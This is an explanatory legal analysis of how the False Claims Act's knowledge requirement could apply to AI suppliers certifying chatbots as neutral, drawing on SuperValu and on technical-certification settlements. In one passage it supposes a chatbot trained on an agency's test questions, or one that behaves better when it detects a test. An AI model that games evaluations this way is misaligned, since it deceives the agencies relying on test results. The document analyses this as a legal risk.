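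Justice Thomas explained the three mental states in the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc.* (2023). Actual knowledge means being aware that the statement is false. For example, a manager reads a report of 12 slanted answers in 100, then signs a certificate promising fewer than 2. Deliberate ignorance means being aware of a substantial risk that the statement is false and intentionally avoiding steps to find out whether it is true. The manager might hear that the test went badly and tell the engineers not to send the report. Reckless disregard means being conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the statement is false and submitting the claim anyway. The manager might know that the last version failed and that nobody has tested the new one, but sign because the invoice is due.

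### United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu

In 2006 Walmart began selling 30-day supplies of many drugs for $4. SuperValu and Safeway, which ran hundreds of pharmacies, offered discounts to compete. Medicare and Medicaid often limited what they paid for a drug to the pharmacy's "usual and customary" price, and whistleblowers alleged that both chains kept reporting their higher retail prices. According to the whistleblowers' evidence, between 2008 and 2012 Safeway charged $10 for a 90-day supply of one cholesterol drug in 94% of cash sales, but reported prices as high as $108.

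The Seventh Circuit ruled for the companies without considering what they had believed. It reasoned that they could not have acted knowingly because someone could reasonably have read "usual and customary" as the retail price and no authoritative guidance had excluded this reading. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that approach, holding that knowledge depends on what the defendant thought when it submitted the claim. A reasonable reading that its lawyers found later does not help if nobody at the company held it at the time.

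The whistleblowers had evidence of what the companies thought. A firm that administered drug benefits had told both chains in 2006 that the phrase referred to discounted prices. SuperValu executives described their discount programme in emails as a "stealthy approach", and a Safeway document warned employees not to put price matching in writing. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the companies had believed their claims were false, because the trial judge had ended both cases before trial.

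A jury later found that SuperValu had knowingly submitted false claims but that the claims had caused the government no damage, so the company was not liable (Arnold & Porter, *No Cause for Concern*, 2025). The trial judge refused the whistleblowers a new trial (Bloomberg Law, *SuperValu Stops Whistleblowers' Bid for New Trial in Fraud Case*, 2025). Their appeal was pending in March 2026, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce announced its brief supporting the company (*U.S. ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc*, 2026).

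### Vague words such as "neutral" and "truthful"

The pharmacies had argued that nobody can know a claim is false if nobody can be sure what its words mean. In the opinion, reproduced in the United States' court filing *Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2023), Thomas answered with the example of a road sign that reads "Drive Only Reasonable Speeds". A driver who sees only the sign may have no idea what the limit is. But if a police officer has told the driver that anything over 50 mph is unreasonable, and the other cars are doing 48, the driver can hardly justify going 80 by saying that someone else might have read the sign differently.

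Much the same reasoning applies to "neutral". Suppose a supplier asks the agency before bidding what the word means, and the agency replies that the chatbot must present both major parties' positions on disputed policies. The supplier's engineers test for this and find that 12% of answers present only one side. After a whistleblower sues, the supplier's lawyers argue that "neutral" could also describe an answer that follows the evidence, even if it favours one party. That reading is reasonable, but it does not negate knowledge if the supplier understood the agency's meaning when it sent its invoices.

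A supplier that honestly misread "neutrality" is in a much better position. Before bidding, it might have written a memo that defined neutrality as following the evidence, then tested the chatbot on that basis. If a judge later decides that the contract required equal space for both political parties, the certificate was false, but the supplier probably didn't know this unless something had given it reason to doubt its reading. A memo written after the lawsuit began would be weak evidence of what the supplier believed when it signed the certificate.

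The word "truthful" creates a different problem, because almost everyone who sells LLMs knows they sometimes invent facts. A manager who certifies that the model is truthful, taking that to mean it never states a falsehood, knows the certificate is false. The manager would presumably say the word meant "usually accurate". A jury could compare that explanation with the company's advertising and its answers to the agency's questions.

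The pharmacies also argued that misstating the law is not fraud. The Court assumed that some such rule might apply, but replied that the pharmacies had told the government what their own prices were, not what "usual and customary" means. Similarly, "the chatbot is neutral" is a statement about the chatbot, even though its truth depends partly on a definition.

Four days after the decision, the government used it in a dispute about attestations. The insurer Cigna had argued that the rules on attesting to its Medicare data were ambiguous. Lawyers for the United States told the judge that ambiguity alone could no longer defeat the case.

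### Four suppliers with the same false statement

Suppose four suppliers each agree with an agency that a "politically neutral assistant" means one with a slant rate below 2%, then bill the agency for one. Each assistant's real rate is 12%.

| Supplier | What it knew when it sent the invoice | Likely result on knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Tested, found the fault and hid it | The 12% result | Actual knowledge |
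| Never tested | Perhaps that there was a risk | Depends on whether it was aware of the risk and avoided checking |
| Tested well and was wrong | A sound test with a good result | No knowledge |
| Certified truthfully, then updated the model | Nothing at first, then the new result | Knowledge only for later invoices |

The supplier that hid its result has almost no defence on this element. Concealment is evidence of knowledge, because people rarely hide a result they think is harmless. Bloomberg Law's *Eli Lilly Loses Appeal of $193 Million Award in Fraud Suit* (2025) reported that, in the drug-price case, the Seventh Circuit held that the jury had reasonably found that the company hid the truth.

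The supplier that never tested is the hardest case. WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Holds That False Claims Act Requires Subjective Inquiry* (2023) points out that the Court described reckless defendants as "conscious" of the risk, which may make the ruling better for defendants than it first seemed. A supplier that never thought about political slant could argue that it was careless but not conscious of the risk. Some other areas of civil law also treat people as reckless if they ignore a risk so obvious that they should have known of it, but the Court left open in a footnote whether the False Claims Act does the same. ArentFox Schiff's *Supreme Court Again Tightens FCA Intent, But Tricky Questions Linger* adds that the Court gave lower courts no guidance on how to decide the factual question of whether a defendant recklessly disregarded a risk.

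An AI supplier may find it hard to rely on this gap. M-26-04 requires terms on the Unbiased AI Principles in every new LLM solicitation, so a company that read the solicitation before bidding knew that slant was a concern. If a manager also cancelled an engineer's proposed bias test because a bad result would be awkward, that is close to a textbook case of deliberate ignorance.

A supplier that tested its chatbot carefully can still issue a false certificate through bad luck. A chatbot with a slant rate of 12% would almost never pass a large random test, but it might pass if the supplier drew its questions from last year's public enquiries, before a new tax became controversial. That would be an honest mistake. This defence is weaker if the supplier ran the test 20 times and kept the one good result, because it also knew about the 19 bad ones.

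The supplier that updated its model may know that its invoices are false in some months but not in others. Suppose the contract runs for a year at $40,000 a month. The supplier installs an update at the start of the fifth month, and an engineer responsible for the monthly certification reads the 12% result in the sixth. The first four invoices are true. The fifth is false, but the supplier did not know that unless it was aware that the update might well have caused a slant and billed without checking. If it keeps billing for a neutral assistant and fixes nothing, the last seven invoices, worth $280,000, are knowingly false. The GSA clause requires notice within seven days of an identified change that materially increases bias, so failing to give notice would be further evidence against the supplier.

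### Does an opaque model make knowledge impossible to prove?

According to Fina and Suzor, AI contractors are likely to argue that if a developer doesn't understand its model, nobody can show that the developer knew the certificate was false. Many models are "black boxes" whose creators cannot fully explain a given output, and the teams that maintain a model may not know how it will behave once people use it.

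A contractor can know that a model is slanted without knowing why. The relevant beliefs are those of the people who make the statement and send the bill. An engineer who counts 12 slanted answers in 100 knows that the rate is too high for the certificate, even if no one can trace the slant to particular parameters. A car maker can likewise know that its brakes fail without knowing the cause.

A model's opacity may even make an unqualified certificate more dangerous for the supplier. The common law of fraud, on which the Court relied in *SuperValu*, covers a speaker who asserts something as fact while "being conscious that he has neither knowledge nor belief" about it. A supplier that certified its model as neutral, and later testifies that nobody can know how the model behaves, will have to explain why it made the certification.

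The argument is more persuasive when the supplier ran careful tests that missed the fault, or when the certificate concerned the cause of the model's behaviour. It has little force when records show that employees knew of the fault. Those records may include:

- internal test results, with the date and the names of people who received them;
- incident logs, such as users' complaints about slanted answers and what the company did about them;
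- warnings from staff, and the replies.

The Fifth Circuit relied on this kind of evidence in *United States ex rel. Montcrief v. Peripheral Vascular Associates, P.A.* (Judge Haynes, 2025), against a Texas vascular surgery practice that had billed Medicare for complete ultrasound studies before its doctors had interpreted the images. The evidence included an early email acknowledging that staff could not bill for a study until a doctor had interpreted it, and meeting notes recommending later billing, partly to avoid audit requests for incomplete records. The practice tried billing later in 2017 but, according to the trial judge, stopped when it realised that about a third of its revenue would arrive more slowly. The appeals court thought this evidence so clear that no jury needed to decide whether the practice had acted knowingly.

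In Haynes, the court reached a different conclusion about a second group of bills. In those cases a doctor had recorded an interpretation in the patient's notes, and the dispute was whether the billing manual also required a separate report. The manual was ambiguous and the email did not mention separate reports, so the court left the question of knowledge to a jury. Evidence of knowledge therefore has to concern the specific falsehood, so a warning that the chatbot gets tax rates wrong doesn't show that anyone knew it favoured a party.

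### When different employees know different things

Suppose a tester measures the 12% slant rate but doesn't know about the certificate, and the manager who signs the certificate hasn't seen the test. Together they have enough information to show that the certificate is false, but neither knows that it is.

The D.C. Circuit considered this problem in 2010, in a case against Science Applications International Corporation. The trial judge had given the jury a "collective knowledge" instruction, which let jurors combine what different employees knew. The appeals court threw out the resulting $6.49 million verdict and ordered a new trial (Gibson Dunn, 2011). It objected to "piecing together scraps of innocent knowledge held by various corporate officials" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *"Collective Knowledge" Rejected*, 2010). The Fourth Circuit had criticised the idea of collective knowledge in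 2003 (Midpage case digest, *United States v. Science Applications International Corp*, 2010).

The rule protects companies from being called dishonest when the fault was poor communication. It could also reward a large AI developer for keeping its evaluation team away from its sales team. But a plaintiff does not need collective knowledge if one responsible person knew enough. That person may be a tester who had seen the certificate and was responsible for checking it. It may also be a manager who knew that test results existed and signed without asking for them, since that can amount to reckless disregard. If the company separated the teams so that the signer would never learn of bad test results, the separation is evidence of deliberate ignorance.

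Automated testing makes it harder to tell who knew what. A developer may run thousands of tests each night and store results that no employee opens. An unread file is weak evidence of actual knowledge, though a plaintiff could ask why the company paid for monitoring but assigned no one to read the alerts.

### Resellers that cannot inspect the model

A reseller usually has to rely on what the developer says about how a model behaves and was trained. The most useful precedent involves Govplace, a small company that sold Hewlett-Packard computer equipment to federal agencies under a GSA contract that allowed only goods from approved countries. Govplace bought the equipment from the distributor Ingram Micro, which passed on the manufacturer's certification that it complied. A whistleblower alleged that some of it came from other countries.

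Judge Wilkins (2014), in *Brady Folliard v. Government Acquisitions, Inc., et al*, held that a contractor like Govplace "is ordinarily entitled to rely on a supplier's certification". Govplace had also explained the arrangement to GSA during several inspections, and GSA had recorded each time that the company complied.

The whistleblower pointed to two warnings. One was an email from a Hewlett-Packard employee about products made in China, but Govplace received it after the sale in question. The other was a rival distributor's price lists, which seemed to contradict Ingram Micro's information. There was no evidence that anyone at Govplace had read them, and the rival had disclaimed responsibility for their accuracy. Arnold & Porter (2014) welcomed the decision but cautioned that reasonable reliance still depends on the facts.

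An AI reseller could rely on this case if the developer has expressly attested to the same fact that the reseller certifies. The final GSA clause helps the reseller because it directs contractors to demonstrate compliance partly through subcontractors' attestations, so the government would have little basis for objecting to a contractor's reliance on them.

But a developer's ordinary documents may not be enough to support a certificate. A model card that reports a score on one bias test is not a certification that the model is neutral. Many developers also warn customers that outputs may be inaccurate. If a disclaimer made the rival's price lists unreliable as evidence against Govplace, a similar one should make a model card less reliable as support for a certificate. The reseller may also have added a system prompt that the developer never saw. Unlike a computer's country of origin, a hosted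 model can change overnight, so an attestation from March is a poor basis for an invoice in August.

If the reseller receives warnings, such as 200 user complaints about slanted answers, it can't keep relying on the developer's attestation without investigating. It should at least ask the developer for an explanation and run its own test, which requires access only to the chatbot.

Sometimes a reseller cannot get the information it is asked to certify. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected to GSA's June draft, which would have made contractors certify, within 30 days of award, whether the LLM had been configured to comply with foreign laws or policies. LLM providers typically do not share this information with their customers. The coalition wanted protection for contractors whose providers refuse to cooperate. Without it, a reseller that guessed the answer and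 signed would know that it had no basis for its certification.

If a developer misled the reseller, the developer's own knowledge matters. O'Melveny's *False Claims Act Enforcement Risks for Companies Using AI* (2026) warns that developers who know their products are subject to government requirements can be liable for causing a contractor's false claims. A dishonest developer can therefore be liable in a case where the honest reseller is not.

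### Must the supplier know that the requirement mattered?

A supplier might admit that it knew its certificate was false but say it thought nobody at the agency cared. In *Escobar*, the Supreme Court described liability as depending on a knowing breach of a rule that the defendant also "knows is material" to whether the government pays. The plaintiff therefore seems to have to prove both that the rule was material and that the defendant knew it was.

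The Fifth Circuit limited that requirement in *Montcrief*. The surgery practice argued that the jury should have decided whether it knew its false bills were material. Judge Haynes replied that *Escobar* concerned misleading omissions, whereas the practice had expressly certified that it had provided the services. She relied instead on a footnote in *SuperValu*, where the Supreme Court wrote that the knowledge requirement "is plainly directed to the falsity of the claims submitted".

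Four lawyers at Covington & Burling, a firm that defends companies in these cases, call the decision unsound in Bloomberg Law's *An Underused, Powerful Tool Can Fend Off False Claim Act Charges* (2026). They argue that the statute doesn't require different mental states for lies and omissions, and that *Escobar*'s wording doesn't distinguish between them either. They also point out that the footnote addressed a different question, whether "information" in the definition of knowledge includes legal as well as factual information. They say most courts to address the issue since *Escobar* have required knowledge of materiality.

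This reading of the footnote is persuasive, since materiality was not in dispute in *SuperValu*. But the Fifth Circuit's rule still binds trial courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. A supplier there that ticks a box each month to confirm neutrality, knowing the statement is false, could not defend itself by saying it thought the box was a formality. A supplier that merely left the problem off its invoice could still use that defence. Elsewhere, a supplier might try the defence in both situations.

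The difference may matter less in AI contracts than in others. If the agency labelled the requirement material, or awarded 20 of 100 points for low bias, the supplier would have trouble claiming it didn't know the requirement was important. Even without a label, a supplier can tell from the agency's questions that neutrality affects payment. The defence is strongest for minor statements, such as a wrong date in a data card.

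### Do published error rates protect a supplier?

A supplier that publishes its chatbot's error rate creates evidence of what it knew. If its website reports a slant rate of 12% and its certificate promises less than 2%, the plaintiff needs little other evidence that the supplier knew the certificate was false. Some companies may therefore decide that it is safer not to publish error rates, or even not to measure them.

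Keeping internal test results private offers a contractor little protection, because a plaintiff can obtain them in discovery and employees who have seen them can become whistleblowers. A contractor that avoids testing altogether risks a finding of deliberate ignorance. O'Melveny advises companies to test their AI before deployment, keep auditing its outputs, and check their products against their claims.

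Publishing a test result protects a supplier best when the certificate contains the same figure. A supplier that measures 12%, publishes 12% and certifies "about 12% on this test" has made a true statement, even if it loses the contract to a better model. The supplier must also keep the figure current. If a later test shows 20%, an invoice that repeats the old figure is a new statement, made when the supplier knows the figure is out of date.

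A general warning that "AI can make mistakes" protects the supplier much less than a specific disclosure would. The agency can't learn from it how often this chatbot takes a side. The warning also shows that the supplier knew of some risk of error, which could hurt a supplier that never tested.

Publishing a figure on a website also doesn't prove that the agency knew about it. A supplier that wants credit for disclosing a test result should send it directly to the contracting officer, with the test method and the model version.

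## What happened in earlier cases about false technical certifications?

Other companies certified products whose performance varies before AI suppliers did. Since 2017, the US Justice Department has settled False Claims Act cases about medical software, body armour, diagnostic devices, computer security and hiring practices. The companies settled before any court ruled on whether they were liable, so most public information about the cases comes from the department's announcements.

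### eClinicalWorks and the certification test

Under a 2009 law, the federal government paid doctors to adopt certified software for electronic health records. To get certified, a developer had to attest that its product met the health department's criteria and pass tests by an independent body. In 2017 eClinicalWorks, one of the largest vendors, settled a lawsuit over how it had obtained its certification.

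One of the criteria required the software to retrieve any standardised drug code from a complete database. According to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*, the company instead typed just the 16 codes that the test required into its software. Testing any other code might have revealed this. The government also alleged that the software kept an inaccurate log of users' actions and, in certain situations, did not reliably check for dangerous drug interactions.

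Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for a New York City health agency, brought the case as a whistleblower, and the government took it over. The company and three of its founders agreed to pay $154.92 million, a developer paid $50,000, and two project managers paid $15,000 each. Delaney received about $30 million. The settlement also covered alleged kickbacks to customers, so the total was not for the false certification alone. There was no determination of liability.

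eClinicalWorks did not send the government the claims at issue. Doctors claimed the incentive payments, and the government's theory was that the company had caused their claims to be false.

The AI equivalent of the 16 codes would be a chatbot that its supplier had trained on the agency's 500 test questions. It might pass the test and still take sides on other questions. This would be harder to discover, because an engineer can find typed-in codes by reading the software, but a model's parameters contain no such list. The best evidence would be the training records or an engineer's testimony. If a model behaves better because it detects a test, but nobody trained it to do so, the case is different because there may be no one who knew the result was misleading.

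The settlement also required eClinicalWorks to pay an outside organisation, for five years, to assess its quality controls and report on them twice a year. The company had to warn customers promptly of safety problems and give them updated versions of the software for free.

### Zylon body armour

A product can pass an honest test and fail later. Only the Japanese company Toyobo made Zylon, a synthetic fibre that Second Chance Body Armor and other firms used in bulletproof vests. The United States bought these vests for federal, state, local and tribal police.

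In *Japanese Fiber Manufacturer to Pay $66 Million for Alleged False Claims*, the Justice Department alleged that Toyobo had known since at least 2001 that its Zylon fiber degraded quickly in normal heat and humidity. The department also alleged that Toyobo published data that understated the problem and, when Second Chance recalled some of its vests in late 2003, began a publicity campaign to persuade other manufacturers to keep selling theirs. In August 2005 the National Institute of Justice, the department's research agency, found that more than half of the used vests it studied could not stop the bullets they were certified to stop. It then withdrew certification from every vest containing Zylon.

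A failure rate above 50% would refute almost any claim that used vests were safe, but it does not prove that the vests were defective when new or that Toyobo knew of the problem in 2001. For that, the government needed evidence of what the company knew about the degradation and how it had reported it. Likewise, a chatbot's failed test in August is weak evidence against a certificate signed in March, unless the supplier already knew that the chatbot's neutrality would not last.

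Aaron Westrick, a law enforcement officer who had worked for Second Chance, sued in 2004. The government joined his case in 2005 and later filed its own against Toyobo. In 2018, Toyobo settled the allegations against it in both cases for $66 million, without a determination of liability. Westrick received $5,775,000 of that.

The department had already recovered more than $66 million from 16 others involved with Zylon vests, including weavers and trading companies. Law360's *Bulletproof Vest Maker Reaches $3.6M Deal In FCA Suit* reported that Second Chance, which was bankrupt, settled through a $3.6 million allowed claim, a debt recognised in bankruptcy but not necessarily paid in full. Its founder, Richard Davis, gave up $1.2 million in frozen assets and paid another $125,000, a sum based on his ability to pay, according to the Justice Department's *Former Second Chance Body Armor President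 Settles False Claims Act Case* (2018). The fibre maker therefore paid far more than the company that sold the vests, but the difference is weak evidence of which was more to blame.

The last defendant was Honeywell, which had supplied a Zylon material to another vest maker, Armor Holdings. According to the law firm Mark A. Strauss Law, the government alleged that Honeywell knew Armor Holdings' implied certifications were critical to the decision to buy the vests. An AI developer would be in a similar position if it knew that its model was slanted and that its reseller was promising neutrality to a federal agency.

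### Alere's diagnostic devices

Alere, a maker of medical tests, settled two cases about devices that sometimes gave wrong results. The later one is the closest to an AI case, because the alleged fault was in an algorithm.

Alere sold INRatio, a monitor for testing patients who take blood thinners such as warfarin. These patients need regular tests because too much of the drug can cause major bleeding and too little can cause clots. The Justice Department's *Medical Device Companies Alere Inc. and Alere San Diego Inc* announced a $38.75 million settlement in 2021 over sales of the monitor from 2008 to 2016. The government alleged that Alere knew from its own research and outside complaints that the software gave inaccurate results for some patients. Alere allegedly concealed the defect for years despite knowing of links to more than a dozen deaths and hundreds of injuries.

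MedTech Dive, a trade publication, adds that Alere allegedly closed its internal investigation as a "business decision" and told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) it had found no deficiencies. If true, that would be strong evidence of knowledge. Alere did not admit liability. The department's announcement mentions no whistleblower.

The earlier case concerned Triage, a line of rapid tests that hospitals used to help diagnose heart attacks, drug overdoses and other emergencies. Alere agreed to pay $33.2 million in 2018, according to the Justice Department's *Alere to Pay U.S. $33.2 Million to Settle False Claims Act Allegations*. Customers had allegedly complained of erroneous results, but the company took no adequate action until FDA inspections led to a recall in 2012. Amanda Wu, a former senior quality control analyst at Alere, brought the suit and received about $5.6 million. This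 settlement also did not determine whether the company was liable.

The government alleged that Alere had billed federal health programmes, or caused others to bill them, for devices it knew were materially defective or unreliable. Neither announcement quotes a certificate that Alere had signed or states what error rate would have been acceptable. As with the knee implants, no court decided how many failures were too many.

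INRatio's errors affected only some patients, and a good average would have done little to help them. A supplier that knows its chatbot is slanted mainly on disputed policies, but reports only the average, takes a greater legal risk than one that has never discovered the slant.

### Cybersecurity scores and plans

Contractors that hold sensitive military data must meet security requirements in NIST Special Publication 800-171, a US government standard. The Defense Department's scale for scoring compliance runs from −203 to 110. Each unmet requirement normally lowers the score by one, three or five points, depending on its importance. Many contractors assess themselves and report the result, much as an AI supplier might report its own bias score.

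In January 2021 MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104. According to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, an outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that its real score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the reported score until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena.

The company had lost six points according to its reported score and 252 according to the consultant's. Two careful assessors might differ by a few points, but they would be very unlikely to differ by 246. The government had set the requirements and the scoring method in advance, so the parties could argue about the score without first debating what "secure" means, but no comparable official scale exists for "neutral".

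MORSECORP accepted responsibility for these facts in its 2025 settlement. It also admitted that it had not fully implemented the required controls, had lacked consolidated security plans for three years, and had used an outside email host without ensuring that the host met the government's security standards. In the published admissions, MORSECORP did not state that anyone knew in January 2021 that the score of 104 was wrong. The evidence of knowledge is much stronger for the 11 months after the consultant's report. A whistleblower started the case and received $851,000.

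Illumina, which makes DNA-sequencing machines, paid $9.8 million in July 2025 to settle allegations under the False Claims Act. According to the Justice Department's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, between 2016 and 2023 the company sold federal agencies machines whose software had security vulnerabilities. The government alleged that Illumina had no adequate programme for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, gave too little support to the staff responsible, and falsely stated that the software followed recognised security standards. Erica Lenore, a former director at the company, brought the case and received $1.9 million. There was no determination of liability.

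Almost all complex software has some vulnerabilities, just as almost any chatbot will occasionally take a side. Besides the vulnerabilities, the government alleged bad processes and a false statement about standards. It did not claim in its announcement that anyone had hacked a machine. An AI supplier that certifies "reasonable efforts" could face a similar case if it had no one responsible for testing, even if nobody could say exactly how often its chatbot was slanted.

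In the most recent of these settlements, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, which supply the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA, agreed in November 2026 to pay $13 million (Starks, 2026, *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government*). The government alleged that from 2018 to 2024 the companies knew they were not meeting their contracts' security requirements. They had allegedly stored sensitive data with a cloud company without proper safeguards and had not written or updated the required security plans. Philip Root, ILC Dover's former director of cybersecurity, brought the allegations and will receive $2.35 million.

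ILC Dover's parent, Ingersoll Rand, said it discovered the problem after buying the company in June 2024 and corrected it by that October. It did not admit liability. A company that buys an AI supplier could likewise inherit responsibility for certificates that its own staff never signed.

The law firm Constantine calls the payment a record in the title of *ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace to Pay Record $13M* (Smoak, 2026). Whether it is one depends on what counts as a cybersecurity case, because the IT company Hill ASC settled for $14.75 million, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Recent Cybersecurity FCA Settlement Demonstrates Heightened FCA Risk to Government Contractors* (2025). Other payments were much smaller. Honeywell Aerospace, for example, agreed to pay $2,042,518 in September 2026, according to the Justice Department's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M* (2026).

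A cybersecurity case against Aerojet Rocketdyne, which makes rocket engines, almost reached a verdict. A whistleblower claimed that the company had misrepresented its compliance with security requirements. The company settled for $9 million (Justice Department, *Aerojet Rocketdyne Agrees to Pay $9 Million*) after the trial had begun (Morrison Foerster, *Aerojet Settles False Claims Act Case*, 2022). Neither side wanted to risk a jury verdict, which might have shown how ordinary people judge a company that discloses only some of its failings.

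### IBM and the Civil Rights Fraud Initiative

Missing security plans and typed-in drug codes are factual matters, but a claim that a chatbot is free of "ideological dogmas" also depends on a contested value judgment. The closest precedents involving such a judgment concern employment.

In May 2025 the Justice Department launched its Civil Rights Fraud Initiative, which uses the False Claims Act against federal contractors and grant recipients that it accuses of illegal discrimination. IBM, the first company to settle, agreed in April 2026 to pay $17,077,043, according to the Justice Department's *IBM Pays $17 Million to Resolve Allegations of Discrimination*.

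As a condition of receiving federal contracts, IBM had to certify that it would not discriminate by race, colour, national origin or sex. The government alleged that it broke this commitment in four ways:

- It tied part of some bonuses to demographic targets.
- It changed interview criteria to obtain "diverse interview slates".
- It set race and sex goals for business units and considered race and sex in employment decisions to meet them.
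- It restricted some training and mentoring programmes by race or sex.

Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026) notes that IBM denied liability and admitted no wrongdoing. The government gave IBM credit for disclosing facts early and for ending or changing some of the programmes. The case seems to have started with the government's own investigation rather than a whistleblower, according to Latham & Watkins' *IBM Pays $17 Million in First DEI-Related False Claims Act Resolution* (2026).

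Larger settlements followed. In August 2026 Deloitte agreed to pay $21.5 million over allegations dating back to 2017 (Justice Department, *Deloitte Agrees to Pay $21.5M to Resolve Alleged Employment Discrimination Violations*, 2026). Accenture has also settled. In November 2026 Lockheed Martin agreed to pay $29.5 million over an internal bonus programme (Olson, *Lockheed Martin to pay $29.5 million to settle federal claims*, 2026). Of that, $22 million goes to the government over the company's federal contracts and $7.5 million to more than 1,000 employees under a separate employment law. Lockheed Martin denied the allegations and said it settled to avoid long and expensive litigation.

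The parties in these cases could probably have agreed on much of what the companies did, since a bonus formula is a written policy. The harder question was whether the policy was illegal discrimination. Similarly, in an AI case about a system prompt, both sides might accept that the supplier told its chatbot to "avoid stereotypes about immigrants" but disagree about whether that instruction is partisan. The judge would have almost no rulings on ideological dogmas to consult, whereas courts have been ruling on discrimination for decades.

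A contested standard can also change between the invoice and the lawsuit. The equal opportunity clause in federal contracts came from a 1965 executive order. Rules under that order required larger contractors to set hiring goals for women and minorities in jobs where they employed too few, but prohibited quotas and preferences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 through Executive Order 14173. A contractor accused over its conduct in 2019 might therefore argue that it honestly believed its goals were lawful, or that the government knew about such goals and kept paying. These arguments would be weaker for a bonus tied to demographic results than for a goal alone. The companies settled, so no court considered these arguments.

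AI suppliers face the same risk with the word "neutral". A later administration might consider slanted an answer that the present one considers balanced, and the Act gives the government at least six years to sue. The supplier's best protection would be a record of what the agency meant by "neutral" when it paid the invoice.

IBM might also have argued that "will not discriminate" is a promise about the future, the defence that succeeded in the Detroit transport case. But the Justice Department said Deloitte had "falsely certified compliance", which treats the certification as a statement of fact. Other courts have yet to decide whether the certifications in these contracts are promises or statements of fact.

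### What the evidence consisted of

| Company and year | What the company stated or implied | Main evidence or allegation | Who brought the case | Payment | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eClinicalWorks, 2017 | Its software met the certification criteria | 16 codes typed in to pass the test | Whistleblower; government took over | $155 million | Not determined |
| Toyobo, 2018 | Zylon degraded slowly enough for use in vests | Knowledge of rapid degradation; misleading data | Whistleblower and government | $66 million | Not determined |
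| Alere (Triage), 2018 | Its tests were reliable | Customer complaints without adequate action | Whistleblower | $33.2 million | Not determined |
| Alere (INRatio), 2021 | Its monitor was reliable | Internal research and complaints that it concealed | No whistleblower named | $38.75 million | Not admitted |
| MORSECORP, 2025 | Its security score was 104 | Consultant's score of −142 | Whistleblower | $4.6 million | Facts admitted |
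| Illumina, 2025 | Its software followed security standards | Inadequate security programme | Whistleblower | $9.8 million | Not determined |
| IBM, 2026 | It would not discriminate | Bonuses tied to demographic targets | Apparently the government | $17.1 million | Denied |
| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, 2026 | They met their contracts' security requirements | Missing plans; unprotected cloud storage | Whistleblower | $13 million | Not admitted |

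None of these cases was based on a product's failure rate alone. eClinicalWorks allegedly rigged a test. Toyobo and Alere (in the INRatio case) allegedly hid or understated bad results, and MORSECORP left a score in place after learning it was wrong. Illumina and the ILC companies allegedly skipped work that their contracts or the standards required. IBM's case was about its policies.

The Triage case is the closest to one based only on failure rates, because the alleged fault was that the devices gave erroneous results. But the government still relied on complaints that had put Alere on notice. The knee implant settlements likewise depended on what the makers allegedly knew.

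This suggests that the government is more likely to take up an AI case when a whistleblower has evidence of what the supplier knew. An internal test showing a slant rate of 12%, along with an email telling staff to leave the result out of the bid, would make a case much like those the department has already settled. Fifty partisan transcripts alone would be weaker evidence, because the supplier could attribute them to chance. Several of the whistleblowers in the earlier cases had held jobs in which they could see this sort of internal evidence, such as quality control analyst or director of cybersecurity.

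But settlements are a biased sample, because the department is more likely to pursue a case with a damaging email and the company is more likely to settle it. The pattern therefore shows what has persuaded companies to pay, not the minimum that the law requires. Even without such an email, a court could in principle find liability from an extreme failure rate if the company must have known about it.

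A settlement also sets no precedent. A company may settle because it expects to lose, because a trial would cost more, or because it wants to keep its federal customers. Disputes about technical products that reach judgment can end quite differently. The guardrail maker Trinity, for example, lost before a jury and then won its appeal.

### False Claims Act cases about AI models

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public False Claims Act complaint, settlement or judgment about how an LLM behaves or how its developer trained it. The law firms that write about such cases are predicting future ones. Among the settled cases, INRatio is the closest to a case about model behaviour, because its algorithm gave wrong results for some users, and eClinicalWorks is the closest to one about model testing. Neither case involved an LLM or training data.

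The lack of cases is unsurprising because the duties are new. Agencies did not have to include the neutrality terms in LLM solicitations until December 2025, and the GSA clause took effect on October 19, 2026. Many suppliers have probably sent few or no invoices under either.

There may also be cases that the public cannot see. A whistleblower must file a False Claims Act complaint under seal, which keeps it secret for at least 60 days while the government investigates. Judges often extend that period, sometimes by years. If someone had sued an AI supplier on the day the GSA clause took effect, the complaint would still have been secret on December 5.

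The earlier cases took roughly two to seven years to resolve. The whistleblowers in the MORSECORP and Illumina cases sued in 2023, and the companies settled in 2025. Delaney's case against eClinicalWorks also took about two years, while Wu's against Alere took about seven. The public might therefore wait until 2028 or later for a settlement in a suit filed against an AI supplier in the spring of 2026.

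Government investigations can also remain confidential until they end, and some end without a payment or an announcement. The lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence that AI suppliers' certificates have been accurate. A government-led case about an AI model could appear sooner than a whistleblower's, since IBM's settlement came 11 months after the department launched its initiative.

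## Who can sue, and how much can they recover?

The citizen who got a slanted answer about a tax lost no money but could still sue the chatbot's supplier. The False Claims Act lets a private person, called a relator, bring a qui tam suit on the government's behalf and keep part of the recovery. The Supreme Court held in 2000 that relators need no injury of their own, because Congress has in effect assigned them part of the government's claim. A rival bidder or one of the supplier's engineers could also sue as a relator, and the Attorney General can sue without one. But most outsiders would struggle to get past the early stages of a suit.

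### The steps of a qui tam suit

The relator gives the sealed complaint and supporting evidence only to the government. A judge can extend the 60-day seal for good cause, as Willett (2026) explains in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group, L.L.C*. While the seal lasts, the government can demand documents and testimony. In a chatbot case, it would probably ask the supplier for its bias tests and the agency for its records of why it chose that supplier.

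The government can then join the case, decline to join, or ask the judge to dismiss it. If it joins, it takes primary responsibility for the case. If it declines, the relator may continue alone, but the government can join later for good cause.

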